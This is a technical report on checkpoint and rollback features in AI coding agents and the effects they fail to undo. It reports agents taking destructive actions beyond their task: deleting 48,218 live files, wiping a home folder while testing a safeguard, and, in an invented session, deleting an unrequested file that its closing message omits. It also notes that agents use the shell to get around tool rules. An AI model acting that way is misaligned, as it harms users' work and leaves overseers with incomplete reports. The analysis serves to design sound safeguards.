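# Checkpoint and rollback features in AI coding agents and what they miss

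## What a coding agent changes, and what it means to undo a change

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file editor or a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer). Agents make mistakes, and a user may notice one only many steps later. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's code editor VS Code therefore keep checkpoints, which are saved states to which a user can later return some part of the agent's work. Returning that part to its checkpoint is called restoring, and it also appears in product menus as "rewind", "roll back" or "undo".

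Most checkpoints cover only the files in the project folder, called the workspace. But the agent's commands can also affect the rest of the computer, its databases and, over the network, other companies' systems. Whether a checkpoint reverses an effect depends on how the agent produced it, where it occurred, and what the user means by "undo", which can refer to several operations.

### The agent loop

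A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call, and control then returns to the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

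Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model's first response contains a call to a shell command that runs the tests, and three fail. The second contains calls to read auth.ts and its test file. In the third round, the agent edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth response is plain text reporting the fix. Between the user's request and that report, the harness ran two commands and changed a file.

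The model keeps no memory between calls. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that in Copilot CLI, the model receives the full conversation history on each call, including all earlier tool calls and their results. Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when it grows too long. Removing the last ten entries from the history leaves the model with no record of those steps but doesn't undo their effects on the computer.

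### Editing tools and shell tools

The amount of information a harness has about a change beforehand depends on the tool. In Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a call that edits a file contains the file's path, the old text and the new text. The harness makes the replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error. Another command creates a file with given contents, and a third inserts text after a given line. All three commands identify the file before it changes, so the harness can copy it first, as Anthropic recommends. The tool had an undo command until the April 2025 version removed it. Claude Code's rewind feature also relies on identifying the file before it changes.

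The harness can learn much less from a shell tool call about what will change. A call to Anthropic's *Bash tool* contains a line of command text, which the harness passes to a running shell, and the harness then returns what the command prints. If the line is "python cleanup.py", the harness has the script's name but no list of the files the script will delete. The same tool also runs tests, installs packages, starts programs and sends network requests.

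The shell's state also carries over from one call to the next, because the harness keeps one shell process alive. This state includes the current folder, the environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) and any running programs. Restarting the shell clears all of these but does not restore a file that an earlier command deleted.

Many agents also have tools that connect them to outside services, such as an issue tracker or a hosted database. These tools often come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared protocol. The protections that apply to the shell may not cover them. Bolin notes that Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what commands can reach, but leaves tools from MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

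### Five layers of state

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state in two. The epistemic state is the agent's context and accumulated information, which a program can always roll back by truncating the context. The world state consists of the changes the agent's actions have made to its environment, and a program can roll these back only in part, depending on the action. Neither kind of rollback recovers the time and computation already spent.

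The division is sound, but "world" is too broad a category for comparing checkpoints because it includes both a source file and a customer's bank balance. Splitting it into four layers helps, and the conversation is a fifth.

**The conversation** is the history that the harness sends to the model: requests, responses, tool calls and results.

**Workspace files** are the source code, settings and other files in the project folder. Programmers usually keep a history of them with Git, a version-control program that records snapshots of a project, called commits. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* distinguishes tracked files, which are in the last snapshot or which the user has added for the next one, from untracked files, which Git leaves out of snapshots until the user adds them. A file named .gitignore lists patterns for untracked files that Git should ignore, such as logs and build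 output.

A project can still need a file that Git ignores. Vite, a tool for building websites, loads settings from a file called .env.local in all cases, and Vite's *Env and Mode* marks that file as ignored by Git. Developers use such files for settings specific to one machine. The project reads the file from the workspace, but the Git history ordinarily contains no copy of it.

**The rest of the machine** includes installed packages, system settings and running programs. *Returning to Development States* (2026) observes that coding agents install packages, modify configuration and start services, but a source-level checkpoint such as a Git diff saves only the changes to files under version control. Even a full copy of the disk would be incomplete, because a running program, or process, holds part of its state in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) finds that existing sandbox methods either save only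 the filesystem and lose process memory, or save processes or whole virtual machines and need a separate snapshot of the disk.

A database could count as part of the machine, and sometimes it is a single file in the workspace. More often, a database server manages the data and changes it on request. The server is a program that may run on the same computer or another. Other programs and people may be writing to the same database while the agent works, so restoring an earlier copy would remove any changes they had made since then, along with the agent's.

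**Services run by others** are the layer furthest from the user's control. Programs reach them through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another. IEEE's *Application Programming Interface* describes an API as a contract that keeps the provider's internal workings separate from outside use. The relevant kind here is a web API, which specifies the network addresses, request methods and response formats that remote programs use to access a service.

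When an agent charges a card through such an interface, the record sits on the payment company's computers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, classes payments and sent messages as external commitments and says they often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey coded expose any rollback mechanism.

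In this report, an external effect is a change to anything outside the state that a checkpoint captures, so whether an effect is external depends on the checkpoint. A new database table is external to a snapshot of the project folder, but internal to a snapshot of a whole virtual machine if the database runs inside that machine. One action can also affect several layers, as when a shell command rewrites a source file, starts a process and sends a request to a remote service.

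### Restoring, compensating and preventing

Database engineers faced this problem long before coding agents existed. Their basic unit is the transaction, a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no effect. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorted the actions inside a transaction by what happens when the transaction fails. Unprotected actions, such as writes to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary database changes, can and must be undone by the system. Real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings, cannot be undone once they have happened. Gray also classed committing a transaction as a real action. The system can therefore easily discard a database change before the commit, but afterward only another transaction can alter the result.

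Three different operations follow from this, and everyday speech calls at least two of them "undoing".

Restoring means putting back a saved state. It requires a copy from before the change and the ability to overwrite what is there now. Nobody has to understand what happened in between, since the same operation reverses a one-letter edit and the deletion of a hundred files. But it undoes good changes made after the checkpoint along with bad ones, and where several parties share the data, it can undo their work too. For this reason, Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, warns against simply returning a system to its original state. Restoring also affects only the copy it overwrites. If an agent has already sent a confidential file to someone, restoring the local file changes nothing for the recipient, so *Can You Undo It?* (2026) does not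 accept a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone.

A compensating action is a second action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one. In Jim Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes another transaction to pay the difference. Gray traced the idea to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter the books but annotate the error and add a correcting entry. Years later, in *A Conversation with Jim Gray* in Dr. Dobb's, he said that after handing someone a dollar bill, he could only go back and ask for it, and "that is really another action".

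Compensation leads to a new state, which may or may not be close enough to the old one. Both the error and its correction stay on record, and the correction may be partial. Microsoft's guide gives the example of a traveller who cancels a flight and may not be entitled to a full refund. Someone also has to work out how to cancel each kind of action, and the cancellation can also fail. The guide therefore advises developers to design each step so that running it twice does no harm, and accepts that sometimes only a person can repair the damage. Zhai and colleagues, who sort agent actions into four classes by reversibility, argue that a better planner or a more capable model cannot remove the burden of compensation once the action has happened. Better tools can remove it, for instance if a service adds a cancellation function to its API.

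Preventing an action means blocking or delaying it before it runs. This is possible because the model only requests a tool call, which the harness then carries out. According to Anthropic, developers can insert code between these two steps to inspect, modify or block the call. If the call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. Microsoft recommends delaying the irreversible steps in a workflow until all critical checks have succeeded.

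Preventing a harmful command leaves nothing to clean up, but it requires judging the command correctly before it runs, and the text of a shell command is a poor basis for that judgement. Anthropic publishes sample code that allows only listed commands and is meant to reject symbols that chain commands together, but it catches those symbols only when they have spaces around them. The company describes the check as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and recommends isolation as the real control. A stricter filter would miss less but block more legitimate work.

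The first two operations are easy to confuse in a chat window. Pressing a restore button makes the harness put back a stored copy, whereas typing "please undo that" sends the model another message, and it responds with new tool calls. If the model rewrites a deleted paragraph from what remains in its context, that is a compensating action, and the new paragraph may not match the old one. If Git has a committed copy and the model runs a command to retrieve it, the model has restored the file.

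### A session of six actions

The following invented session involves all five layers. A developer runs a small online shop with a Python program on the server and a website built with Vite. A database server stores the shop's data outside the workspace, and there is a separate development copy for testing. The developer asks a coding agent to remove an unused field from the customer records, check that the site still works and then bill one customer for an outstanding $20. The agent takes six actions that change something outside the conversation.

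| | Action | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits models.py, the file that defines the customer records, with its editing tool | Workspace files |
| 2 | Deletes .env.local, a file that Git ignores, with a shell command | Workspace files |
| 3 | Starts a development server, which keeps running | Rest of the machine (a running process) |
| 4 | Drops the field's column, and the data in it, from the development database | Database |
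| 5 | Charges the customer $20 through a payment company's API | Service run by others |
| 6 | Emails the customer a receipt | Service run by others, and then the customer's mailbox |

Each action also adds a tool call and a result to the conversation, so the first layer changes six times. Nobody asked for the second action, and the agent's closing message does not mention it. The developer reads that message, finds that the site no longer starts properly and that the invoice belonged to a different customer, and asks the agent to undo everything.

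## Snapshots of the agent's own file edits

The most common kind of checkpoint covers only changes made with editing tools. Before an edit, the harness copies the file and links the copy to the user's latest request so it can restore the old contents later. Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Amazon's coding agent Kiro work roughly this way, while GitHub's Copilot CLI takes Git snapshots of the whole project folder. Copying single files takes little storage because the harness stores only what the agent is about to change, and it also works in projects that don't use Git.

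### How Claude Code saves and restores a file

Anthropic explains the feature in its guide for Claude Code users. Anthropic's *file checkpointing* covers the same mechanism for developers who use the Agent SDK, a library for building other programs on Claude Code's harness. For the edit to models.py in the invented session, the sequence is as follows:

1. The developer sends a request, and Claude Code creates a checkpoint for it.
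2. The model responds with a call to an editing tool, naming models.py.
3. The harness saves a copy of the file's current contents.
4. The harness makes the edit.
5. If the developer later restores that checkpoint, Claude Code writes the saved contents back over models.py. It also deletes any files that the agent has created with its editing tools since the checkpoint.

Claude Code tracks file changes made with three tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, an earlier version of the SDK page, lists them as Write, which creates or overwrites a file; Edit, which changes specific parts of a file; and NotebookEdit, which changes cells in Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code with its output).

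Claude Code creates one checkpoint per prompt, however many tool calls follow. Suppose a user sends one prompt to refactor a file and a second to add tests. Returning to the second prompt keeps the refactored file and removes the tests. If the user had asked for both in one prompt, there would be no restore point between them. A long unattended run can therefore have only one restore point, at its start. Users who want more restore points have to split their requests or make Git commits along the way.

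Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. Several checkpoints can share a snapshot, so when an old checkpoint drops out, Claude Code deletes only the snapshots that no remaining checkpoint uses. It also keeps each file's first snapshot, which its VS Code extension uses to show what has changed over the session. A periodic clean-up deletes all of a session's snapshots, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one. A user who tries to rewind after that may see the message "No files were restored". Before the clean-up, a user can close the program, resume the session and still rewind, because Claude Code saves checkpoints with the conversation.

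Typing /rewind, or pressing Esc twice when the input box is empty, opens a list of the session's prompts. After choosing one, the user can:

- restore both the files and the conversation;
- restore the conversation and keep the current files;
- restore the files and keep the conversation.

Two other options summarize part of the conversation and leave the files unchanged. The options that restore files appear only if Claude Code has tracked file changes to revert, so they are missing from the menu if the agent changed files only through shell commands.

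In the Agent SDK, developers must turn on file checkpointing both in the session that makes the edits and in any resumed session that reverses them. The SDK's rewind function restores files but not the conversation, and a program can call it without waiting for a person. For risky operations, Anthropic recommends one pattern in which the program stores the latest checkpoint, runs its own check while the agent works, and rewinds as soon as the check fails.

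### What a rewind leaves in place

Anthropic lists several kinds of change that a rewind does not reverse. The broadest is any change a shell command made to a file, with one exception that depends on what the editing tools had already done to that file.

Rewinding also leaves most edits by subagents in place. A subagent is a second agent that the main one starts to handle part of a task. It uses the same editing tools, but Claude Code usually leaves its edits out of the session's checkpoints, and Anthropic tells users to revert them with Git. Rewinding does undo edits by a skill (a packaged set of instructions for a particular job) that runs as a subagent in the foreground, during the user's own turn. However, such skills run in the background by default, and rewinding doesn't undo the edits they make there. A subagent's editing call also names the file in advance, so the gap comes from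 Claude Code's record-keeping, not the editing tools, and Anthropic could presumably change that.

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path, and a hard link is a second name for the same stored data. Writing through either can change a file that the project shares with something else, so Claude Code skips linked files when it restores and reports how many it skipped. Linked files are common in some projects. The JavaScript package manager pnpm puts hard-linked files into projects, and some developers keep their settings files in one place and link to them from elsewhere. To reverse a change to a linked file, the user has to make a compensating edit by hand or ask the model to make one.

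Before version 2.1.216, a Claude Code rewind wrote and deleted through links at the paths it tracked, so it could damage files outside the project. Version 2.1.216 stopped following these links. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (July 2026) lists the change as a protection against "link-based manipulation". A rewind now also skips a file if its parent folder no longer leads to the same location, or if Claude Code can't safely read the saved copy. These checks make a restore less complete but less likely to overwrite the wrong file.

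Claude Code normally doesn't capture edits that the user makes in another program or that other sessions make at the same time, though it may if those edits affect a file the current session has also edited.

### A file that both a tool and a shell command have changed

A restore replaces the whole file, so it can reverse changes that the harness never recorded. Suppose the agent removes the field from models.py with Edit, then runs a shell command that renames a function in the same file. If the developer then restores the checkpoint from before the request, Claude Code overwrites models.py with the copy it saved before the edit, which undoes both the edit and the rename.

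Anthropic's two current pages seem to disagree about whether a rewind undoes file changes made by shell commands. In the guide for Claude Code users, the company says it cannot. On the SDK page, it says a rewind doesn't undo them unless an editing tool had modified the same file in the main conversation. The second wording is more exact. Claude Code doesn't track the shell command's changes, but if an editing tool had also modified the file, a rewind overwrites the file and those changes with it.

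The order of events matters too:

| What happened to models.py after the prompt | Copy the harness holds | Result of a restore |
|---|---|---|
| Editing tool, then shell command | The original file | The original file returns, without either change |
| Shell command, then editing tool | The file as the shell command left it | The tool's edit disappears, but the shell command's change stays |
| Shell command only | None | Nothing changes |

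The second row follows from when the harness makes its copy, though Anthropic doesn't discuss this case. The row applies only if the agent had not edited the file earlier in the session, because an earlier edit would have given the harness an older copy to use.

Overwriting the whole file can also destroy good work. Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, updated in November 2026, states that restoring a file discards any edits the user made by hand after Kiro took the snapshot. The same happens to changes made by a code formatter. That loss is trivial for the many developers who run a formatter automatically, because it can run again, but hand-written corrections are lost unless the developer saves a copy before restoring.

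Kiro differs from Claude Code mainly in its restore options. Restoring a checkpoint always rewinds both the files and the conversation. A separate Revert button undoes only the file changes from the agent's latest turn, and users can start a new chat from an earlier point in the conversation without changing the files. Like Claude Code, Kiro doesn't track changes made by shell commands, and it also doesn't track those made by tools from MCP servers.

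### VS Code

VS Code takes a snapshot of the affected workspace files before it processes each request. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that checkpoints are on by default in chat sessions that support them. To restore one, the user points to an earlier request, selects Restore Checkpoint and confirms. VS Code then returns the files to their earlier state and removes the later requests from the conversation.

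Restore Checkpoint has no option to keep the conversation, but two other features are more selective. In sessions that use Microsoft's Copilot harness, the editor lists pending edits with an Undo button that reverses one change, one file or all pending edits without affecting the conversation. Although these edits are called "pending", the agent has already saved them to disk, and the project runs with them. In sessions that allow it, the user can also reword an earlier request. VS Code then reverts the file changes from that request onward and sends the reworded request to the model.

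Microsoft says a restore does not reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments (releases of software to the servers that run it) or changes that tools made to external services. It tells users to rely on Git and each service's own recovery controls for these. Microsoft's *AI features cheat sheet* adds that stopping the agent doesn't undo completed work. If the developer in the invented session had pressed Stop just after the agent charged the wrong customer, the agent might not have sent the receipt, but the charge would have remained.

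Microsoft's advice on reviewing changes doesn't cover every case. The list of pending edits shows only changes from supported editing tools, so the company recommends also checking Git's view of changed and untracked files. In the invented session, neither would show the deletion of .env.local, because the agent deleted it with a shell command and Git ignores the file. A developer who followed the advice would find out only when the site failed to start.

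### Cursor

SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build at the end of November 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product keeps its agent harness, while *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a rebuilt agent architecture. The documentation and forum threads discussed here predate the change, so details may differ now.

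According to a copy of Cursor's documentation dated 26 June (Tech Dev Notes, 2026), the agent creates a checkpoint before making significant changes and captures the state of all modified files. The user can preview the files at any checkpoint before restoring it. Cursor stores checkpoints on the user's machine, separately from Git, and recommends them only for undoing the agent's changes. In the forum thread *Cursor 3*, the company gave a simpler rule: Cursor creates a checkpoint on every prompt that leads the agent to change code. An older Cursor page adds that checkpoints don't track manual edits and that Cursor cleans them up automatically, though it doesn't give a retention period like Claude Code's 30 days.

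Cursor's checkpoints work only in local sessions. In *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, a user could not find the restore button, and Cursor replied that it is absent from cloud and background sessions by design, because the agent there changes files in a remote environment and not in the local workspace. The user's local copy is therefore safe, but the agent's remote copy has no restore button. Even in a local chat, the button appears on a prompt only if the agent has finished and edited files after that prompt, and it does not appear on the most recent message.

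It is less clear what Cursor does with files that Git ignores, because its documentation on checkpoints doesn't mention them. A July 2026 request listed on Cursor's forum, titled "Include .gitignored files in checkpoint", implies that Cursor was leaving such files out, at least for the person who wrote it. A title is weak evidence, but if it is right, Cursor could not restore .env.local even after an edit by its own editing tool, and Git would have no copy either. Until the company documents the behaviour, it is safer to keep a copy of such files outside the workspace.

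### Failures within the promised scope

The gaps described so far follow from the design. On Cursor's forum, users have also reported restores that failed on files they should have covered, and the company has confirmed some of these faults.

In *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, a user reported that the undo button removed a message from the chat but left the agent's edits in the file. Cursor called this a known bug that occurs when the editor doesn't display the agent's changes correctly. The Keep and Undo buttons then fail to appear, and restoring a checkpoint breaks. Cursor advised users to make a Git commit before large agent sessions. The user had seen the problem in versions 2.5 to 2.7. *Rollback to checkpoint stop working?* described the same symptom in version 1.3.0, from July 2025, though the cause may have been different.

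A second confirmed fault is worse because it destroys files. *Critical Data Loss Bug* reports that when a user working on a remote machine pressed Undo on a single file, every file the agent had touched earlier reappeared in the list of changes, and Cursor deleted them all from disk. Git could recover the committed versions of tracked files, but untracked files and uncommitted work were lost. Cursor's reply confirmed that it was already tracking an issue in which undo deletes files instead of reverting them, and that a few other users had seen similar behaviour. It also said that on remote workspaces, old state from the agent's session was leaking into what Undo affects.

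In *Rewind doesn't work when opening old chats in CLI*, a user with a June 2026 build of the command-line version could not rewind after resuming an earlier chat. Cursor also said that this problem was on its side. In *Cursor restore doesn't work*, a user complained that restores missed some changes in long chats. Cursor replied only that it had finished work to make rollbacks more stable and would release it soon.

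Other reports each rely on one user's account. In *Lost dozens of files*, the agent had moved an app's code to another folder with a shell command. The user says that restoring an earlier checkpoint deleted the moved files and did not put them back in their old location. This is plausible because a restore that treats the files in the new folder as the agent's creations will delete them, and the editing tool would not have saved copies from the old folder, since a shell command moved them. *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk* describes a machine with about 69 checkpoint folders, although the chat offered no restore button. The snapshots had survived and only the button was missing, since the agent could still copy the saved files back into the workspace.

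Users can also blame checkpoints for losses that something else caused. One user lost all uncommitted changes when Cursor ran `git stash` and `git reset` during a session. The company said in its reply to *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* that checkpoints use neither command and that a bug in a different internal operation appeared to have caused the loss. It expected that the user could recover the work from Git's stash, where the first command had put it.

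People post on a bug forum when something has gone wrong, so these threads can't show how often restores fail, or whether Cursor is less reliable than Claude Code or VS Code. The confirmed faults do show that the files may not have been restored even when the chat has been rewound. Opening one of the affected files after a restore, or comparing the project with its last Git commit, takes a few seconds and would reveal the first fault. Dealing with the second fault requires a commit or other backup made beforehand.

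### The six actions after a restore

Suppose the developer in the invented session selects the original request in Claude Code and restores the files, instead of asking the agent to undo everything. Claude Code brings back the old version of models.py because the agent changed that file with its editing tool (action 1). VS Code and Cursor should do the same in a local session.

This is the only one of the six actions that the design undoes. The agent deleted .env.local with a shell command (action 2) and had never edited it with a tool, so the harness has no copy. The development server keeps running (action 3), the column is still missing from the development database (action 4), the $20 charge stands (action 5) and the receipt remains in the customer's mailbox (action 6). The restore may also introduce a new fault, because models.py again defines a field whose column no longer exists.

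## Why shell commands escape file checkpoints

In the invented session, restoring the checkpoint did not bring back `.env.local` because the agent had deleted it with a shell command. A harness could detect `rm .env.local` and copy the file first, but many other commands could have deleted the same file without including its name.

### What the text of a command leaves out

To save the right files before a shell command runs, a harness would have to work out from the text which files the command will change. Some ordinary commands show why it usually can't:

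- `rm *.log` deletes every file in the current folder whose name ends in ".log". The shell turns the pattern into a list of names only when the command runs, so the result depends on what the folder contains at that moment.
- `make clean` runs whatever commands the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, lists under "clean".
- `npm install` downloads a project's JavaScript packages and may also rewrite package-lock.json, which records their exact versions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives this as an example of a change that its agent's log of file edits misses.
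- `python cleanup.py` runs a script, which may start a second script that does the deleting.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two workspaces in which an agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, to remove old build output and compile again. The Makefile deletes only the build folder in one workspace, but deletes the source code and the Git history in the other.

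Reading the scripts as well as the command would help, but a script's effects can depend on values that exist only when it runs. In a July 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to point the variable $HOME at a temporary folder and then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. A command containing "$HOME" looks the same whichever folder the variable points to.

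Punctuation can also change which files a command affects. Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a script, written by Codex, that was supposed to remove Python's cache folders. The script put backslashes before quotation marks and passed the result from one Windows shell to another, which parsed the backslashes differently. This reduced the path to a single backslash, which Windows interprets as the top of the current drive, and the script deleted the contents of the user's F: drive.

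Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever reach a given instruction, such as one that deletes a file. In practice, harnesses first face a simpler obstacle because many commands start compiled programs whose source code isn't available. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) treats such programs as black boxes and proposes saving the old version of each file when a command overwrites it. This removes the need to predict what a command will change, but it requires support from the filesystem, below the level at which most harnesses work.

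Rules that match the text of commands have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77, the agent could use the shell to get around the rules on its built-in tools. In 52, a filter on command text failed because it did not examine what the command would do. A filter that blocks `rm` must also catch `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file. The reports are mostly complaints and security findings, so they show how these protections fail but not how often.

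### Workspace, machine and running processes

A shell command normally runs with the user's permissions and can change any file the user can, unless a sandbox restricts it. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks they examined involved harm outside the project folder. One agent corrupted and then deleted a settings file while installing an MCP server, and the user lost every server configuration and access token in it. Another agent removed the whole set of compilers and build tools while trying to fix a missing header file.

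The location of a change determines how much of the disk a snapshot must cover to reverse it. A copy of the whole workspace could restore .env.local, even though the agent deleted it through the shell, but it would not restore a deleted compiler or a settings file in the user's home folder, because those are stored outside the workspace.

Running processes are a separate problem. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the workspace after shell commands as well as edits, but states that anything left in a process outside the workspace survives a rewind. A program that read its settings at startup may keep using them after the rewind until someone restarts it, and one that writes to the workspace may overwrite files the harness has just restored.

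### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The post was gone by the time TechRadar covered it on 25 September in *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, so the surviving details come from news outlets. Antipov (2026) noted in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

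The project was software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, then fix and test the copies without touching the originals. The agent completed ten of eleven repair jobs without trouble. The eleventh job was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the "mirror".

An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one. The mirror contained 614 links to folders in the live project. These were junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. A safe deletion removes only the links, but the agent's script treated them as ordinary folders and deleted their contents from the live project.

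According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributed the other 48,218 to the live project. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, so the developer had little chance of stopping it by hand. The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

A check on the folder name would probably not have caught the error, because when a script starts in the mirror and follows a junction, the path of the file it deletes still begins with the mirror's name, even if the file is somewhere else. Claude Code's rewind would not have restored the live files either. If the agent had created the cleanup script with its editing tool, a rewind would only have deleted the script.

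The deletion also reached the project's .git folder, where Git keeps its history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows shadow copies (the system's disk snapshots), but none of the coverage reports that the developer recovered anything.

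A similar accident a month earlier ended better. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude to build a system for cleaning up agents' temporary files. Claude wrote a "safe" delete script meant to work only inside the /tmp folder, then tested the restriction by telling the script to delete the home folder, and the restriction failed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* put the loss at 700 GB, including a week's work. Many of the files were also on GitHub, and Codex pieced others together from fragments in places like session logs and /tmp. In both cases, recovery depended on whether other copies existed.

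### Taking a snapshot before risky-looking commands

A harness that can't identify the files at risk can copy the whole project before any command that looks dangerous. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, does this if the user turns checkpoints on. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that they are off by default because most users never restore one and the snapshots take up storage. Hermes keeps them in a shadow repository, a hidden Git repository separate from the project's own. It takes a snapshot before its two file-editing tools run and before these shell commands:

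| What the command can do | Commands that trigger a snapshot |
|---|---|
| Delete files or folders | `rm`, `rmdir`, `shred` |
| Copy or move files, possibly over existing ones | `cp`, `mv`, `install` |
| Rewrite or shorten a file | `sed -i`, `truncate`, `dd`, output redirects (`>`) |
| Discard work with Git | `git reset`, `git clean`, `git checkout` |

Hermes only has to detect the `rm` command, not work out which files `rm *.log` will delete. This solves the wildcard problem for files the snapshot includes. But the list of commands it detects doesn't include `make clean`, `find -delete` or `python cleanup.py`. An agent that writes its own cleanup script, as in the September case, would run it with a command like `python cleanup.py`.

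The order of commands also matters, because Hermes creates at most one checkpoint per directory in each turn. If the agent edits a file and then runs an unlisted script, restoring the snapshot from before the edit also undoes the script's damage. If the script runs before the edit, the snapshot already includes the damage.

Nous Research limits what Hermes includes in snapshots to save storage. Hermes skips directories with more than 50,000 files, not counting excluded folders such as node_modules, so a project as large as the one in the September case could be close to the limit. By default, it also leaves out files over 10 MB. It never takes a snapshot of the user's whole home folder. If a snapshot fails, the command runs anyway.

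Willison (2025) quotes the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` from a 2025 incident in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The last item, `~/`, is the user's entire home folder. If Hermes ran this command, it would recognise `rm`, but its snapshot would cover the project at most. Hermes also keeps its shadow repository inside the home folder, so the command could delete the checkpoints too.

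By default, Hermes restores only files whose current contents match what its editing tools last wrote, so that it keeps the user's own edits. It skips files those tools never touched, which, as Nous Research words the rule, would include a file that only a shell command had changed. The user has to add `--all` to restore such files, but this also overwrites any edits made by hand. If Hermes has no record of writing any file in the project, it does a full restore automatically.

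In the invented session, the agent has edited models.py, so the default restore would apparently skip .env.local. Using `--all` would restore .env.local if the snapshot contained it. Nous Research lists dependency and build folders among the exclusions but does not say whether Hermes also excludes files that Git ignores.

### Restoring only when a command fails

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, makes restoring automatic. The system treats each command as a small transaction and decides whether it has succeeded from the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes and that is zero, by convention, for success. The algorithm works as follows:

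1. A policy engine classifies the command as safe, unsafe or uncertain.
2. If the command is safe, such as `git status` or `ls`, the system runs it without a snapshot.
3. If it is unsafe, such as `rm -rf /` or the disk-formatting command `mkfs`, the system blocks it and returns an error.
4. If it is uncertain, such as `pip install` or `sed -i`, the system copies the workspace and then runs the command.
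5. If the exit code is not zero, the system restores the copy and tells the agent that it has done so. If the exit code is zero, it discards the copy and returns the command's output.

A command can fail partway and leave a project in a state nobody intended, as when a package installation stops after changing some files. Restoring the saved copy of the workspace removes those partial changes.

Yan tested a prototype on a 250 MB Python project, with 20 attempts in each of four categories. The prototype ran all the safe commands, blocked all the listed destructive ones, restored the files after every induced failure and kept every valid change. A `pip install` took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the increase between those times is about 39%. Most of the delay came from copying the workspace. At the same rate, every uncertain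 command in a 10 GB workspace would take more than a minute longer.

The perfect scores are weak evidence about the most damaging kind of mistake, a harmful command that the policy misses and that then succeeds. None of the four categories consists of such commands. `rm .env.local` returns zero when it deletes the file, because the command has succeeded. Even if the policy had classed the command as uncertain, the system would have made a copy containing `.env.local` and then discarded that copy. A cleanup script that deletes the wrong 48,000 files without an error also returns zero.

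The rule can also discard correct work. Test programs usually return a non-zero code when a test fails, so a command that makes a correct edit and then runs the tests can lose the edit because of an unrelated failure. `grep` also returns a non-zero code, 1, when it finds no match. When an agent joins commands with a semicolon, the shell normally reports only the exit code of the last one, which can hide an earlier failure.

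Keeping the copy for longer would fix part of this. Hermes keeps up to 20 snapshots per project by default, regardless of exit codes, so a user who notices a deletion later may still be able to reverse it. This uses more storage and still depends on someone noticing the deletion.

### Judging a command by what it did

Wu and colleagues also take a snapshot before running a command and restore it if necessary, but they base that decision on the command's effects instead of its exit code. Their system, Caper, runs each shell command in a container and records the files it changes, the network connections it attempts and any passwords or keys it reads. A second language model receives a summary of these records, limited to 8 KB, along with the user's request, and decides whether to keep the result or restore the snapshot. In one case, the second model blocked a script that was supposed to check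 a project's dependencies because the summary showed that it had read the .env file and tried to contact outside addresses.

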